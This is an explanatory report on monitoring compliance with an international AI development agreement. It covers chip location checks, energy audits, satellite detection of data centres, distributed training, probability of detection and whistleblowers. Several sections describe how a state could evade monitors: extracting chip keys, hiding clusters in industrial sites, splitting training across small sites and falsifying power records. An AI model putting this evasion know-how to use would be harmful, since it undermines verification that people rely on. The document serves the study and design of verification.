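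An agreement would also change who does the monitoring. China does not enforce American export controls, and the countries that smugglers send chips through have had limited reason to. If all of them signed an agreement, their customs services could share records weekly and ask the receiving company to show them the servers. Chinese officials would have promised to help, although a government running the secret project would obstruct them.

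Past smuggling shows that false declarations can get tens of thousands of chips past suppliers and customs officers who rely on documents. It is weaker evidence of how states would behave, because a government might not need to smuggle if it could divert chips from a declared data centre or make its own.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is meant to replace the paper record with a signal from the chip itself. The best-known method works because no signal can travel faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the round-trip time gives the maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

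Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 through optical fibre. Because the signal has to go there and back,

maximum distance = speed × delay / 2.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of the chips after 6 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, the chip could be no more than 900 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

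A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, so it could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network. Someone trying to fake the location can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Reply times can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, so each large site needs a landmark fairly close by.

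The check also depends on the key staying secret. Suppose a smuggler left an ordinary computer in Johor to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer could not produce the signature, and forwarding the question to Shenzhen would take too long. If the smuggler could extract the key and copy it to the computer in Johor, the computer would pass the check. Extracting the key from well-protected hardware is difficult, but a state has more time and better laboratories than a trader.

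Satellite navigation would not work as well, because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside most data centres and are easy to fake. Timing also reveals less than an exact position would, and the landmark has no access to the data that the chip is processing. Transformer reports that developers have tried the method successfully on Nvidia's H100. It also cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The top of that range is about what the servers cost in the single shipment that Malaysia stopped in June.

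A chip that does not respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or on a network that its owner has deliberately cut off from the internet. The last valid response shows only where the chip could have been at that moment, and someone could have moved it since. Training does not require an internet connection, so a stolen chip can be used for it without ever responding.

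Inspectors have reason to visit a site when its chips stop responding. If 200 chips stop replying in the same week, the operator should be able to show an inspector the chips or explain what happened. A supplier could refuse to sell the operator more chips until it does. Without a consequence like this, a violator could evade tracking by disconnecting its chips.

### The bills in Congress and Nvidia's software

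No American law yet requires this kind of check, but the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the act in early December 2026 for the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

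The Act might not lead the Commerce Department to require signal timing. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to impose a requirement and let it choose between several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require random or short-notice visits. Operators who knew when inspectors were coming could move missing chips back in time for the count. The department could prevent this by requiring random inspection dates in its rules.

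Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has opposed the bill, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), Nvidia publicly maintains that known diversion is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggling supplies about a third of China's compute.

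Nvidia also objects that foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American company, and buy from competitors such as China's Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Nvidia replied that they contain no back doors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely. Locating a chip by signal timing requires neither, and the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not turn it off. Beijing would still have reason to worry about an American company holding a list of where China's chips were. An agreement between the United States and China would need to let both countries check the software and share control of the landmarks.

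Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate. A chip that never contacted the licensing system would eventually stop working. This requirement would be much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and Beijing oppose.

Nvidia has also expanded its own tracking. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an initially optional program to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use it. The program can verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to visit sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 processors, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000.

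The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It is not one of the three chip bills that leaders cleared for the defence package. Informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An informant could earn up to $30 million from a $100 million fine, which might tempt an employee of a smuggling firm more than a share of its profits would.

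### Chips already sold

Better tracking of new exports would do little to find chips that have already disappeared. A dealer in Shenzhen holding them has no reason to install an update that would reveal their location, and older chips may lack the necessary security features.

An agreement would therefore have to begin with each country declaring the chips it has. Monitors could compare the declaration with sales records, but uncertainty about smuggling would limit the comparison. Epoch AI's range for China spans 1.3 million H100e. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, outsiders could not tell from that estimate whether it had declared everything or was still hiding more than a million.

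Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the chips missing today will soon be a small share of the world's total. They will still be able to train a dangerous system, however, if the compute needed to do so keeps falling.

### Chips from other factories

TSMC's records and Nvidia's keys don't cover chips that China makes for itself. These are a small part of the total for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. But if Nvidia sells 10 million H100e, 4 per cent of that is 400,000, far more than a dangerous project would need under most of the proposed thresholds.

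Monitors could estimate this output from China's purchases of foreign memory and chipmaking machines. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would press American allies to stop selling the machines to China. This might slow Chinese production, but it could also make monitoring harder, because as China learned to make its own equipment, there would be fewer foreign sales records from which to estimate how many chips its factories could produce. An agreement covering Chinese chips would need inspectors, or at least counting equipment, inside Chinese factories.

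### Rented chips

Developers who rent chips abroad don't need to move them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into the matter. A location check would not have detected this use, because the chips were where their owner said they were.

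Smuggling estimates also leave out this rented capacity. Epoch AI counts only equipment that physically enters China, and its data on chip owners lists rented chips under the cloud company. Monitors need the cloud company's customer records to learn who is using the chips, and those records may list only a subsidiary or an intermediary.

The November rule on remote access is meant to obtain these records through export licensing. Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see. A customer could misuse the exemption by describing training as work on recommendations, and the data centre would notice only if it knew something about the computation.

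The rule's limit, about 750 H100s, is also high compared with the strictest proposals. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would complete 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 39 days. A customer could do that within the rule's limit, and could rent the same amount from several unconnected companies under different names. Each company would then have accurate records of its own chips but couldn't see the whole project.

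## Energy use and visible infrastructure

Chips that disappear from sales records still need electricity to run. Ownership records might show that 100,000 chips are missing, but to find them, monitors have to look for the electricity they use, the heat they give off, and the buildings and equipment that provide power and cooling.

### From chips to megawatts

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat because they do no mechanical work and send out almost no energy in their signals. An operator who cannot remove that heat has to shut the chips down within minutes. Removing all the heat from 10,000 H100s by evaporation would use about 500 tonnes of water a day.

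The power a project needs depends on its chips. The table compares the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed so far with two of the largest sites in Epoch AI's database: Stargate Abilene in Texas, which OpenAI uses, and New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Their figures include 30 per cent for cooling and other overheads, the average across the database.

| Compute | H100s at 1.4 kW each | At Abilene's efficiency | At New Carlisle's efficiency |
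|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1.4 MW | 1.1 MW | 1.6 MW |
| 10,000 H100e | 14 MW | 11 MW | 16 MW |
| 100,000 H100e | 140 MW | 105 MW | 165 MW |

A violator can draw less power by training for longer. A training run of 10^25 operations on H100s uses about 10 gigawatt-hours, which could be spread over 100 days at 4 MW or 400 days at 1 MW. The slower run is harder to see, but monitors have four times as long to find it.

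Newer chips can provide the same computing capacity with much less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100e and that its computers need 237 MW. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by late 2028, about 63 per cent less power per H100e. A secret project could save power this way only if it could get the newer chips.

### Three places to look

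Monitors can look for signs of a hidden project in a utility's records, in the equipment that brings power to a site, or in the building and its cooling system. The records show how much electricity each customer uses and when. Most offices use far more by day than by night, while a training run draws power around the clock, so an auditor would pick out large loads that barely change.

Power equipment is mostly outdoors, where outsiders can see it. A large site usually needs a substation, which lowers the voltage from the transmission lines, and some sites have their own gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts learned this way about Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. They estimated that a new substation would supply about 150 MW because it was roughly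 the same size as one whose capacity the local utility had published. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

Satellite images of a data centre building are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed that builders had not finished the foundations. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which gives analysts many chances to notice one. Once a site is open, ordinary images show little change apart from the cars outside.

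Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed activity at the cooling systems and substations. The image has a resolution of about 3.5 metres. A building full of AI chips could look much the same, so heat alone does not show which kind of computing a site is doing.

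### What an energy audit needs

National electricity totals would not reveal a secret project. China generates about 1,100 gigawatts on average, so a 140-megawatt site would use about 1/8,000 of that, far less than the grid loses on the way to customers. Auditors would need hourly readings for individual customers and a list of what each customer claimed to use the power for. They would also need permission to visit any site whose use they could not explain.

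A government with a secret project could falsify the readings by ordering the utility to delete a customer from its records or change the figures. Auditors could guard against this by putting their own meters on substations. If a substation delivered 50 MW, and customers' bills and normal losses together accounted for only 36 MW, the auditors would know that 14 MW was missing from the records. They would not yet know where it was going, and a state could refuse to let foreigners install meters on its grid.

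A violator that generated its own electricity would not appear in these records. Generating its own power might once have looked suspicious, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centres to do so could make it normal. Auditors would then have to look for the generators and their fuel.

Even accurate readings do not show what a customer is using the electricity for. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest can draw 500 MW. A steady load of 140 MW could come from any of these types of facility.

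Auditors could distinguish some large electricity users from data centres by checking what they produce. A smelter uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours to make a tonne of aluminium, so an owner who hid a 140 MW data centre in a smelter's electricity bill would have to explain why the smelter was producing about 88,000 tonnes a year less than its power use implied. A cryptocurrency mine has no physical product, but its owner could show the coins it had earned. A hospital or a military base would be harder to check because its output does not depend so directly on its electricity use.

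A similar comparison, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "power accounting", could expose extra chips in a declared data centre. If a company declared 10,000 H100s and its site drew 20 MW instead of the expected 14, the extra 6 MW could power about 4,000 more. But Epoch AI finds that data centres typically average only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. If the declared chips averaged 70 per cent of full power, the company could run 3,000 hidden ones at full power and still use no more than 14 MW. A mixture of old and new chips, or of AI chips and ordinary servers, would make the expected power draw even less certain.

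### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers usually begin with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database. If the source gives only a rough location, they search satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

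Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Researchers compare the images with public documents. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which may list how many there are and how much power each can supply.

To estimate a site's size, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They have compared these features with the cooling capacities of hundreds of commercial products, so they can calculate

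power used by the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one building on the Omaha site, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

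The researchers then estimate the number of chips by dividing the computers' power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type of chip, they infer it from records of what the owner bought and when. They would have no such records for a hidden site with no known owner, so they might estimate its power accurately but not its compute.

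Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger if researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but one data centre of this kind can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI thinks this design will become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

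When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). This is the figure given earlier for chips matched to particular data centres. By late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites, and by 3 December its share had risen to 46 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 79 per cent).

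The remaining compute is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, covers the United States best and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It also warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because a secret project with 10,000 H100s would need only 14 MW.

Finding a site without published clues is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, since many look like other industrial buildings. It says automatic detection is still mostly conceptual.

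### Clymer's test

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tried to automate part of the search by building a classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite image shows a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

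A perfect score on larger sites is stronger evidence the more sites were tested, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number. With 10 sites, a program that recognised only 74 per cent of larger sites would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. A program that recognised 86 per cent would have about the same chance with 20 sites, as would one that recognised 95 per cent with 60 sites.

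The test also leaves the minimum detectable size unclear. It included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 2,300 to 7,100 H100s), so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

A larger test of the same kind would still be weak evidence about hidden projects, because it would measure how well the program recognised undisguised data centres. In a better test, one team would disguise several sites and another would use the program to search for them among thousands of ordinary buildings. This would also show how many false alarms the program produced.

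### What disappears as a site gets smaller

A site with 100,000 H100e needs a power connection that few other customers have, and enough cooling equipment to fill a large area. A site a tenth of that size does not stand out by its power connection, because many factories and hundreds of other data centres draw 10 MW or more, so analysts depend more on the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what analysts would see at three smaller sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100e.

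| Compute | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Shops and other small businesses |

Ten thousand H100e fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would be unusual on a building that small. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. An analyst can therefore look for a small building with an unusually large amount of cooling for its size. A violator could remove this clue by putting the same chips in a much larger building.

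A site with 1,000 H100e would normally have no cooling towers, because they are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. It would instead use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Many hospitals and hotels have them too, and sharper photographs would show the boxes in more detail but not what they were cooling.

A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Its power use is not distinctive either, because millions of American businesses draw about as much.

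*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. A government could replace the ordinary servers in a data centre it already owned with AI chips. It might have to add cooling, but analysts would see a common kind of upgrade to a known data centre, not a new site.

### Deliberate concealment

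Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if the owner tries to hide them. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult but acknowledge that there has been little research on concealment.

If a state put 10,000 H100s inside a steelworks that already draws 200 MW, the chips would raise its power use by 7 per cent. That increase could be mistaken for higher steel production, and the existing cooling system could remove much of the extra heat. Running 100,000 H100s there would raise power use by 70 per cent. The steelworks would then probably need a new power connection and more cooling, both of which satellites might detect.

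An underground site is hidden from view, but its builders still have to remove the excavated rock, and its operators have to bring in power and release heat. Nearby sensors could detect vibrations from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search a whole country, and note that vibration dampers could defeat them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised industrial site, largely because big training clusters need frequent repairs by hand.

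Satellite images are more useful if somebody can visit the places that look suspicious. Without inspections, a government can claim that an unusual cooling plant is a cold store or a military communications centre. Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite images with inspections. They also suggest checking declared data centres against their building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

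Even imperfect imaging can deter a state from the fastest option, building an ordinary data centre in the open. A state with suitable mines, factories or military bases gives up less by hiding a data centre there.

### Training across many small sites

A developer could also avoid notice by dividing the work among sites too small to stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. At 1.4 kW per chip, each site would draw 7 MW, which is within the range that Clymer's test left uncertain. If the work were divided among 100 sites with 1,000 H100s each, each site would draw 1.4 MW and could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital.

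The main technical difficulty is communication. In a common training method, groups of chips process different pieces of data and then combine the changes to the model that each group has calculated. They normally do this after every step, perhaps every few seconds. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, a full set of changes at two bytes per number is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about a minute at 25 gigabits per second and almost half an hour at 1 gigabit per second.

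Researchers have reduced this burden by letting each site complete many steps before it shares its changes. Google has trained some of its Gemini models across several data centres, though with very fast connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state could accept the loss of efficiency, since a government determined to cheat could afford even a 30 per cent higher cost.

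MIRI's draft treaty faces an extreme version of this problem because it leaves clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored. The draft forbids linking such clusters for a joint training run, but their owner could deny that they were linked. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how well such a joint run would work. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to larger runs than anyone has yet attempted this way, so its results are uncertain.

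In response, MIRI proposed also monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters most for older chips. Nvidia's A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. The old rule would have let a violator keep about 50 A100s in an unmonitored cluster, while the new one would allow only 16. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

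Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as 19 American homes, so electricity records would be almost useless for finding it. MIRI relies on three other ways of catching the violator. Governments would locate most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them might report the network. The United States and China could also carry out inspections, at random or on suspicion, and look for network traffic between one site and the rest. MIRI admits a violator could disguise this traffic but thinks it highly unlikely that the whole operation would stay secret.

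This argument depends mostly on the number of sites. If there were 20,000 sites and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 86 per cent. With 20 larger sites, each a hundred times more likely to be exposed, the chance would be only 18 per cent. MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would make those larger sites illegal unless the owner registered them, but it would not by itself help inspectors find them.

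*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends monitoring both chips and data centres, but relying more on tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search only for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. That search would still be difficult, but the number of hidden chips would not grow.

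## Combining incomplete signals and handling false alarms

An unusual cooling plant may belong to a cold store, and a missing shipment of chips may be sitting in a warehouse, so neither alone proves that anyone is running a secret AI project. If the chips disappeared near the cooling plant, and an electrician who worked there says he wired up rows of servers, each clue could still have an innocent explanation, but it is much less likely that all of them do.

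When the IAEA checks nuclear programmes, it compares what its inspectors collect with what the government reports and with other information, such as public sources and tips from other governments. Monitors of AI development could similarly combine chip records, power data, satellite images and human sources. How much this helped would depend on how often each signal was wrong and whether the signals tended to be wrong together.

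### A search among 1,300 sites

Suppose monitors are looking for one covert AI site among 1,300 large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so 1,300 is near the top. The range is probably too low, and it leaves out factories and cryptocurrency mines that use as much power. The error rates used here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for disguised sites.

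The monitors begin with thermal satellite images. Their test flags a covert site 90 per cent of the time and an innocent site 5 per cent of the time. It therefore flags about 65 of the 1,299 innocent sites, and the chance that any one flagged site is the covert one is

0.9 / (0.9 + 65) ≈ 1.4 per cent.

The test is wrong about nearly every site it flags because innocent sites so heavily outnumber covert ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

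Suppose the monitors add two tests. One compares a site's electricity use with its declared business, and the other compares chip deliveries with the equipment installed. Each flags a covert site 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 5 per cent of the time, and the three tests' errors are independent. The monitors can then choose how many tests a site must fail before they act.

| Rule for flagging a site | Chance of flagging the covert site | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
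|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the thermal test | 90% | 65 | 1.4% |
| Fails any of the three tests | 99.6% | 185 | 0.5% |
| Fails at least two tests | 93% | 9 | 9% |
| Fails all three tests | 58% | 0.2 | 78% |

The odds explain why agreement between the tests is such strong evidence. Before any test, the odds that a given site is the covert one are 1 to 1,299. A failed thermal test is 18 times as likely at a covert site as at an innocent one (0.9 / 0.05), and a failure on either of the other tests is 16 times as likely. Failing all three changes the odds to

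(1 / 1,299) × 18 × 16 × 16 ≈ 3.5,

or about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the site being covert, which is 78 per cent.

The best rule depends on what happens to a flagged site. If inspectors only visit it, they could flag every site that fails two tests. That would take about ten visits and give them a 93 per cent chance of reaching the covert site. If other governments would impose sanctions or sabotage the site, even requiring three failed tests would be unreliable, because only 78 per cent of accusations would be correct. It would also miss the covert site 42 per cent of the time.

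The 78 per cent figure assumes that a covert site exists. If the chance of that is only 10 per cent, a site that fails all three tests has about a 26 per cent chance of being covert. Monitors who forget this may treat an alarm as strong evidence even when they had little reason to expect a violation.

False alarms also accumulate over time. Even under the strictest rule, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one innocent site fails all three tests. If the monitors repeated the tests every year and the errors were independent from year to year, the chance of at least one such false alarm in ten years would be about 80 per cent, so an agreement meant to last that long needs a way to survive a false alarm.

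If false alarms lead to punishment, they weaken deterrence too, because a state gains less by complying. In the formula used earlier, G is what a violator gains if nobody discovers its project, C is what it loses if somebody does, and p is the chance of discovery. If f is the chance that a complying state suffers the same loss because of a false alarm, violating pays when

p < (G + f × C) / (G + C).

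When G and C are equal, a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm raises the chance of discovery needed for deterrence from 50 to 60 per cent.

### Signals that fail together

Real sites may fail several tests for the same innocent reason. An intelligence agency's ordinary computing centre might give off a lot of heat, use more power than its declared business would need, and buy its chips through a front company. If 20 of the 1,299 innocent sites were like this and always failed all three tests, a site that failed all three would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being the covert one.

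A shared cause can also make every test miss the covert site. If the three tests were independent, the site would escape all of them only 0.4 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2). But a competent security service could suppress several signals at once by ordering the utility to falsify its records, giving the chip importer false papers, hiding the cooling equipment inside a working factory and isolating anyone who might talk. A single cover story, such as a military communications centre, would explain the guards, the electricity use and the refusal to admit visitors. If the service had a 30 per cent chance of suppressing all the signals together, the site's chance of escaping would rise from 0.4 to about 30 per cent.

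Monitors gain most by adding sources that the suspected government does not control. If one ministry can alter all of a country's electricity records, a foreign supplier's invoices or another country's satellite images add more than a second set of those records, because the ministry would have to deceive different people in a different way.

Baker and colleagues describe their six proposed layers of verification as "largely independent", but the three that involve people all depend partly on those people's loyalty. A service that recruits only committed staff and watches them closely weakens all three.

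Adding layers also helps only if they cover the route the violator takes. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work was done as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A rational violator chooses the route that monitors are least likely to detect. If they would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the violator builds a hidden data centre and faces a 30 per cent risk of being caught. It might also split the project between routes, keeping each part too small to notice.

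However, each layer of monitoring can make the others harder to defeat. Someone who wants to tamper with a chip's security features needs engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan. A state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how. Baker and colleagues value satellite images partly because avoiding them can expose a project to more reliable methods of detection.

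### Plan A's estimate of hidden compute

In its analysis of covert projects, the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently and that China begins a well-run effort to divert chips one year before the agreement starts. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

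The word "unambiguous" matters because the United States might have suspicious trade figures or a report from a single informant and still not be sure. Monitors could therefore already have weak evidence of some of the diverted compute in the estimate, and whether they find it would depend on how they follow up that evidence.

Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so even 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In online discussion of the plan, its forecasters gave a median of 1.5 million before allowing for detection, and said that the covert project has about 500,000 in one branch of the scenario. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s would reach the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 83 minutes.

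Plan A can tolerate this much hidden compute because it lets the declared projects keep growing. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the covert project has. The plan also restricts new algorithms more tightly than new chips, because knowledge of an algorithm can leak to a secret project while computing capacity cannot. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, also say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Both accounts rely on the AI Futures Project's analysis, so neither independently confirms it.

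One reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The forecasters mainly answer that it would have too little compute to progress quickly. But they consider covert projects much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI systems are already doing much of the research, because a hidden copy of those systems could continue the work.

The forecasters also expect monitors to have further chances to find a project after the chips disappear. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and ways of verifying AI work without exposing private data. They are less sure without those technologies, but still think monitors would very likely find a project of this size. The lie detectors are a weak point in the plan because they would have to be more reliable than any that exist now. Baker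 and colleagues advise against developing such detectors because governments could abuse them.

The project's numbers are tentative. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, a member of the team acknowledges that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The post also describes Tom Davidson's objection that the plan adds "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. A false alarm that ended the agreement would then be more dangerous than under a plan that limited the number of chips.

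A critical review of *AI 2040: Plan A*, also titled *AI 2040*, argues that the plan is only half of a deal because it details how to make compute visible to both governments but includes no procedures for deciding what to do. That gap matters when evidence is ambiguous, because somebody has to judge whether a discrepancy in the chip count is a clerical error or part of a secret project. If the two governments judge this separately, they may reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

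### People who might talk

Epoch AI drew its known smuggling cases from indictments and press reports, which often depend on people who talk or keep incriminating records. A secret AI project would have many such people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built the data centres, maintained them and supplied their equipment.

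The chance of exposure grows with the number of staff and the length of the project. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of exposure is 39 per cent in one year and 78 per cent over three years. With 50 people, it is 5 per cent and 14 per cent.

Many of those people may not know what they are working on. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, and most did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union knew much sooner because it had sources inside, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who understood the bomb's design. A rival may therefore learn of a secret project from one well-placed person, even if thousands of workers keep it from the press.

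Whistleblower programmes try to make such disclosures more likely. An employee under surveillance cannot safely use a website or telephone hotline, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require each state to send relevant staff on regular visits to an office secured by the monitors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody outside could tell who had reported something. There, employees could read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret project might still notice that a declaration described a training run that never happened.

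A state could send impostors, or only its most loyal employees, to be interviewed. Monitors could check the interviewees against published research and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs required. But TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees, too many to interview, so monitors would have to concentrate on people in the most revealing jobs. For example, a state would need hardware security specialists to defeat the security features in AI chips, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students.

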